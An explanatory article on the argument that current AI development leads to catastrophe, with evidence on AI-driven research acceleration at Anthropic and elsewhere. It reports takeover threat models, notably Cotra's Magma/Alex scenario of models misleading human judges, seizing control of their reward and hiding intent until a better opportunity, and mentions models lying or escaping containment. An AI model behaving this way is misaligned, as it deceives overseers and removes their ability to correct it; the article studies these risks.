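# The argument that the current course of AI development leads to catastrophe

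## What does the argument claim?

The trajectory argument is that artificial intelligence (AI) development, if it continues on its current course, will probably end in catastrophe. Academic researchers, employees and heads of AI companies, and some legislators have made versions of it. They worry about where development is heading, because companies keep making AI systems more capable and have strong reasons to continue, but nobody has yet shown how to control a system much more capable than people. Few of them think that today's systems could cause the catastrophe.

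### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Writers differ on what counts as AGI, so two people who forecast it for different decades may disagree only about the definition. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. It remains hypothetical, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that it has no agreed technical threshold.

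Catastrophe can mean mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Mass death and loss of control can each happen without the other. With an AI system's help, someone could engineer a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves the survivors in control. An AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and people can no longer stop or correct them, could in principle leave most people alive. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the narrower term "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. He thinks the permanent, unintended disempowerment of humanity would very probably qualify, whether or not anyone dies.

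The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them. Pace is how fast the capabilities of the frontier as a whole increase. The default path is what happens if companies and governments make no major change to how they develop AI.

### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous amount of text. At each step the network predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. The resulting base model continues text very well but makes a poor assistant. In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, the blogger Linch (2026) remarks that a base model might answer a request for help with taxes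 with an obscenity, because people online often reply that way. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, human judges or automatic checks score the attempts, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

No one writes a goal into the system. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and whatever goal-like tendencies result are spread across the parameters. Developers can look up every parameter's value and still not know what the system will pursue in a new situation. Research on how networks work internally has made some progress, but Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes (2022), pointed out that finding an unwanted aim inside a system is easier than replacing it. Developers therefore rely heavily on behaviour, but the same good behaviour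 can come from more than one aim.

### The premises

Linch sets out the argument in four steps and Carlsmith in six, and their steps do not match. The version below also covers money, rivalry and time.

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and may rise faster once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.
2. Investment keeps the rise going.
3. Rivalry between companies, and between states, stops any one party from slowing down.
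4. Systems built by present methods may not stay under human control once they are much more capable than people.
5. Loss of control over such systems, or deliberate misuse of them, could be catastrophic.
6. On the default path, adequate safeguards will not be ready in time.

The conclusion is that catastrophe is likely if AI development continues on its current course. The argument fails if capabilities level off before they become dangerous, if neither loss of control nor misuse would do harm on that scale, or if safeguards are ready first. The prediction of an AI takeover depends on the claim about control, but a reader who rejects that claim can still expect a catastrophe from misuse, because an obedient system will also obey someone who wants to make a pathogen.

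Investment and rivalry, by contrast, are reasons to expect the world to stay on the default path. They raise the probability of catastrophe but aren't strictly necessary for it, since a single company with no competitors could still misjudge what it had built. The possibility that progress speeds up likewise adds to the risk but isn't necessary for it. Carlsmith notes that people often take the argument to require a sudden jump in capabilities, one actor far ahead of the rest, or recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do it faster). He thinks serious risk can arise without any of these.

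The premises about control and harm are stated with "may" and "could", which isn't enough to conclude that catastrophe is "likely". That conclusion requires probabilities. If four premises must all hold, each has to be about 84 percent probable, given the ones before it, for the conclusion to reach even odds. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his own six premises and got roughly 5 percent by 2070, which he later revised to over 10 percent. He warned that people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. He also warned that people struggle to fully imagine the earlier premises having come true when they judge the later ones, and that the product is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

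### History

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that people would not have to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

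Good was an optimist when he wrote his paper, which opened with the statement that human survival depends on building the machine early. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998. In it Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he had added the premise that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

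Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first book to bring the argument to a wide public. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent agent could in principle have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He compared humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. His argument was about superintelligence in general, however it came about.

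Two essays of 2022 tied the argument to the way companies actually train models. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity;
- reinforcement learning on human feedback, across many kinds of task, is enough to produce models that can advance science by themselves;
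- companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic measures against a takeover.

Cotra illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Training makes Alex a capable planner that understands its own training well. The human judges sometimes make mistakes, so misleading them sometimes earns a higher score than honesty does, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns the score. The damage is small while Magma keeps Alex in the laboratory. Then Magma sets many copies to work on research, and its staff understand less and less of what the copies do. At that point the copies can get more reward by taking control of its source than by pleasing the people who give it. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalizes it, the copies may only learn to wait for a better opportunity. Cotra calls this exact story very unlikely, and her own main forecast was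 slower and messier, but she expected the reasoning to carry over.

Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, rewrote the case for lay readers. He imagines asking a model a question on which he is mistaken. When he marks the true answer as bad and the false one as good, he rewards the model for telling him what he will believe. Having a panel audit the answers doesn't solve the problem, because the training then rewards whatever convinces the panel. He concluded that disaster is "likely" by default, which he defined as more than 50/50. However, he found the step from unintended aims to aims best served by defeating humanity less convincing than the rest of the argument, and he judged the more detailed discussions of it inconclusive.

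In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't give a mechanism or a probability, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that the concern had reached the top of the industry, but they don't support any particular premise of the argument.

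In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, emphasizes the circumstances in which AGI is being developed. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a handful of private companies racing to build AGI with little outside oversight, at a time of weak institutions and high international tension. Aguirre sees four ways for such a race to end: agreement or outside force stops it; one party wins and then stops the others; the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue; or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Rivals, some of them nuclear-armed, would see a party close to winning as a mortal threat and would have a motive to sabotage or attack it. Developers who reach superintelligence at about the same time will have done too little of the slow work needed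 to control it. Aguirre therefore considers stopping the race the only acceptable outcome.

The reasoning depends on governments believing that AGI gives decisive power, and a government that doubted this would have much less reason to attack. Aguirre also includes a wider range of harms than most, such as unemployment and a flood of convincing false media, which are serious but would not by themselves be a catastrophe in the sense defined above.

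By November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was using the phrase too. He wrote on X that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. In the text reproduced in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that a good future is possible but probably requires "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path' in front of us". He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician who said he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still examining the proof. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang inferred that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that he criticized colleagues for "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence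 as inevitable.

Wang drew criticism from two sides, according to Common Dreams. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian broadly agreed with him but complained that he had named no alternative. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence is coming and said the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

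### What "likely by default" means

Karnofsky compares his method to asking where a ship is pointed now, as opposed to where it will end up. "Likely by default" is a claim of that sort. It gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that nobody changes course, and the overall probability also depends on how likely a change of course is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | default path) × P(default path) + P(catastrophe | changed path) × P(changed path)

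To use invented numbers, if catastrophe is 60 percent likely on the default path and 10 percent likely on a changed one, and the chance of staying on the default path is 30 percent, then the overall probability is 18 plus 7, or 25 percent. Someone with these beliefs can say that disaster is likely by default but unlikely overall. Cotra was explicit that her argument was conditional. She adopted the assumptions about racing and minimal precautions "not because I believe they are true" but to see what would follow without further effort. Anyone who cites her essay as a forecast of takeover leaves out that condition. Wang also meant his remark conditionally. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a follow-up post in which he says that "this path is not inevitable".

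The default path changes over time, so a probability that someone assigned to it in 2022 does not automatically apply in 2026. Wang's follow-up pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to the safety accords that Meta and its competitors had signed. Cotra's 2022 picture of minimal precautions includes neither kind of step. Whether such steps count as a major change is a matter of judgement. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang does not say whether Meta's own approach is part of the default path.

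### Three strengths of the claim

People who broadly accept the argument disagree about how strong its conclusion should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In their view, it makes little difference which company builds it or how careful its staff are, and the only safe course is not to build it.

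Carlsmith and Linch think the risk is high but can be reduced. Linch allows that the companies' patchwork of safety measures might work, though he would not want to bet everyone's lives on it. If they are right, better tests, regulation and safety research each reduce the risk, and it makes sense to argue about which reduces it most.

Others think the risk depends mainly on pace, the position closest to the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Carlsmith makes part of the case for this view. He expects warning signs from weaker systems, such as lying to their users or breaking out of a contained environment, but these help only if they come long enough before highly capable systems. Aguirre likewise thinks humanity could perhaps adapt to many of the disruptions he lists, but only with much more time. Carlsmith doubts that time is sufficient, however. Training a system not to lie may teach it to avoid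 only the lies that people detect. And the world still hasn't solved climate change, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach consensus on the problem in the 1980s.

A reader's comment under *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case on the forum LessWrong, shows where the strongest version of the argument and the pace version differ. The commenter imagines that researchers have three years to work with nearly human-level AGI before anything is obviously superintelligent, and guesses that this would make takeover about three times less likely. Such a period would help only if the control methods that researchers develop on nearly human-level systems still work on far more capable ones.

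## How fast is AI advancing, and is AI speeding up its own development?

Few people dispute the trajectory argument's first premise, that AI capabilities are rising fast. It is harder to tell whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate depends on benchmark scores, which are becoming less reliable, and on internal evidence that Anthropic mostly kept secret.

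Even a correct estimate would not show whether progress will keep speeding up. Research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, so a feedback loop sustains itself only if AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

### Time horizons

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks. Once models score close to the maximum, researchers need a harder benchmark, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. METR got around this by measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to problems on which an expert can make progress in 8 hours. METR then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve of how its success rate falls as tasks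 get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50 percent.

A model with a horizon of five hours completes about half of the test tasks that take a person that long. This doesn't mean it can replace a person for five hours, since the tasks are mostly self-contained software work with a clear way to score the result. The horizon is also much shorter at a higher success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who needs the work to be right 80 percent of the time would have to hand over tasks about a tenth as long.

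METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled every year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the new figures to calculate growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Other estimates of the recent doubling time range from 89 days, in METR's January table, to about four months, from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later that year. The post also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing at the same rate once it is large.

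By the spring of 2026, the best models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's time-horizon test could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model it tested in March. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already very uncertain, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to a lack of data. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of very fast progress up to early 2026, but they can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

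### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical method assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit the observed results. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided other models' results link the tests they did take. The points have no natural unit. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167.

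Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without long reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, training them to work through a problem at length before answering. Individual scores are less exact than the straight trend suggests. The 90 percent interval for o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress at the current rate.

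Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were responsible for it. A new training method can therefore speed up progress considerably without any feedback loop, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up AI research.

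The index also has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it is built from. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than the tests meant to measure it, and that the tests' reliability is increasingly in doubt. When the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the differences between their scores depend on a few hard or faulty questions. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay adds that people write new benchmarks in reaction to new models, and developers train new models with the benchmarks in mind. Either practice might produce straight lines on the graph regardless of how the underlying capabilities were changing.

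### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released. Its staff use the newest models before the public does, so an outsider who sees only the released ones may notice an acceleration late. METR's data included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended between July and October 2026.

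Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the processing power used for training), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so the assessment can't show whether safety research was getting a growing share.

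METR's main finding is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two. The 1.9 figure compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean the models are twice as capable. METR's overall judgement is that progress has been "around twice" as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

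The result varies considerably with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower number. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from faulty measurement.

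dprkay drew METR's graph again under other assumptions. Anthropic's most capable models used to belong to its Opus family, but in 2026 it introduced a larger family, Mythos. A single upward jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data well too. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for researchers to make use of the new model, it becomes 1.69 times as steep. dprkay thinks METR is right that the pace is now about double, but suspects that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. He also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, because the error bars are very large. A jump would matter for the forecast, since a company can introduce a larger model family only occasionally, while a steeper line may continue.

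Anthropic had already published lower figures than METR's. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The article explains that METR's number is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models. About six weeks before METR's report, the Opus 5.5 system card had given at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

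| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |

These estimates aren't independent, because nearly all of them use the same company's scores on the same kind of test. Their agreement makes a simple calculation error unlikely, but it is only weak evidence that the models are also improving faster at work that is harder to check. METR itself was unsure about this, and its text, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high because the AECI concentrates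 on tasks with verifiable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, and because the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR had expected little acceleration overall. Research has diminishing returns and much past progress came from larger training runs, so doubling the pace would require a remarkable increase in something else. The team was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

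Suppose that the effects simply add up. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. If the new rate is instead 1.4, the figure METR obtained from all developers' models, AI would add only 0.32.

The attribution is a judgement, and not everyone at Anthropic shares it. dprkay notes that METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who favours an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation. Two of the eleven quoted researchers named hiring as one of the biggest factors. Staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" of such contributions.

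Anthropic's staff give far higher estimates of their own speed. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. An engineer who now writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

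There is also experimental evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial using data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. When wunan discussed an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of two times, someone replied that such reports are probably too high for this reason. The trial is now old, and its successor was inconclusive. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helps least, which biases the estimated speed-up downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

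Another argument relies on code output rather than self-reports. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled, provided each line of code is worth as much as before. In one textbook model, for example, output is the square root of the product of coding and other work. If other work is unchanged, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

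The answer changes if other work is a strict bottleneck, so that extra code is useless without more of everything else. Commenters on Kwa's post worked out that if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much of everything, and they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Since Anthropic reported eight times as much, either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the new code adds little. As an example of the second possibility, one commenter said his team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The evidence from code makes a large effect plausible, but its size depends on an economic assumption that nobody has tested inside Anthropic.

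### What Anthropic had said, and what it withheld

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses, among other things, the danger that its models will automate research. METR reviewed the relevant sections of two of them. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also neglected the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to fully automate it.

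By August the company's public position was that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. It thought "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public document understated the acceleration.

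The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's published safety rules), Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". This doesn't show that Anthropic falsified anything, but it does show that a company's choice of words can matter a lot when only the company can see the data.

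In September, Anthropic had also published a different measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and leading supervised work is very different from choosing the research direction.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The blogger thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. So readers with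 full access might still disagree about the conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others a road map for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also says that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to state, and that the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His road-map argument makes sense only if Anthropic has found methods that speed up research, but those methods may not involve AI.

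### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's AI agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June they did less work than people. Among researchers who use coding agents, the median daily use is worth more than $600 at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users exceed $7,000. OpenAI also said it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

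Those figures measure how much AI labour goes into research rather than how much research comes out, and a company can triple its use of agents without tripling its discoveries. In a further report in mid-November, OpenAI found only a small increase on a metric similar to METR's. This fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers better than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Perhaps Anthropic has pulled ahead in its use of AI for research, or perhaps the AECI makes its progress look faster than it is. Nobody can yet tell which, because the comparison involves two companies and two different metrics.

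The technologist Ramez Naam is sceptical that an intelligence explosion has begun. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from September 2026, he points to OpenAI's tests on real research tasks, where he sees no improvement across successive models. If AI were rapidly getting better at research, he would expect those scores to rise along with the others. His objection is important because the feedback loop depends on AI's ability to do research. However, scores on a small set of difficult tasks can stay flat for a while and then rise quickly, and models can speed up research through routine engineering long before they can do a whole project.

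In an independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the result is consistent with what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that AI does much of the execution while people still judge what is worth doing and whether a result is sound.

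Revenue offers a check on the pace of AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but the combined revenue growth of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises toward Anthropic's as Anthropic makes up more of the total.

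### A simple model of the feedback loop

METR's estimate describes a single doubling of the pace, with people still in charge of the research. It doesn't address whether full automation would lead to runaway acceleration. A small model shows what that depends on.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. Let *R* be all the research done so far. Suppose that *A* grows as a power of *R*, and that AI systems do all the research, so that its speed is proportional to *A*:

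A ∝ R^r  and  dR/dt ∝ A

The exponent *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever total research doubles. When *r* is low, improvements quickly become harder to find. To double *A*, the AI systems must multiply *R* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. The systems also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

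If *r* is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The numbers in the following table are illustrative and assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
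| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | Runaway; all later doublings fit within about 20 months of the start |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | Runaway, but over about 55 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | Growth continues but slows down |

With *r* = 2, the model reaches ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, in less than 20 months. It then predicts infinitely many more doublings in the weeks that remain, which is impossible. Something outside the model must stop the process, and the important question is whether that happens after two doublings or ten.

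Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI used historical data to estimate it in several areas of software, and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but values above 1 in some other areas. In a 2025 model for Forethought, a research organization, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both sharply accelerating progress and progress that quickly slows. Estimating *r* is difficult because research effort, computing power and software efficiency have all grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

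In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a newer economics paper on whether the feedback in this loop could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't settle that, because Anthropic's staff, compute and spending on AI agents have also been growing, and enough growth from outside the loop can raise the pace for a while even if *r* is below 1. A pace that kept rising while those other inputs grew no faster than before would be evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

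### What could slow the loop down

The model assumes that research speeds up in full proportion to software efficiency, *A*. In practice researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't provide more hardware. If research speed grows only as *A* to the power *a*, where *a* is less than 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With *r* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, that factor is 1, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is steady instead of running away within 20 months. With *a* = 0.3, the doublings lengthen from 6 months to 6.9 and then 7.9. A moderate shortage of compute can therefore prevent a runaway even when returns to research are quite favourable.

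More efficient software partly offsets the shortage, because it lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. But many discoveries about large models may only show up in large training runs, which use much of a company's compute and take weeks or months. If a fifth of a research project's time is spent waiting for runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast AI researchers would finish it only five times faster. They might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, and the argument over bottlenecks is largely about how far better choices can make up for limited compute.

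Physical limits set in later. Every task requires some minimum amount of computing, and *r* should fall as developers approach it, though nobody knows how far current software is from that minimum. Better chips and more power stations would keep progress going, but until robots can build the factories and grid connections, people have to build them at the usual pace of construction. None of these limits guarantees that progress stops at a safe level. Two or three quick doublings before a bottleneck slows progress could be more than safety researchers can keep up with.

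METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic has redacted the underlying analysis. dprkay points to some limits that outsiders can estimate. Spending on agents per researcher at OpenAI seems to have doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, and it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again.

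### Forecasts

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict full automation of AI R&D would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought extend the idea beyond software, arguing that AI able to do research could bring about a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. They worry that people and institutions would have to deal with new weapons, new forms of surveillance and questions about the rights of digital minds all at once, faster than any government is ready for. That problem would arise even if the AI systems did exactly what their developers wanted.

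In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Pachocki and Clark help lead companies that are trying to build such systems. Their inside knowledge makes the warning worth taking seriously, though people who work on a technology may overestimate how soon it will succeed.

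METR's assessment led many people to expect all this sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. thezvi puts the measured pace several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid takeover, and says a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

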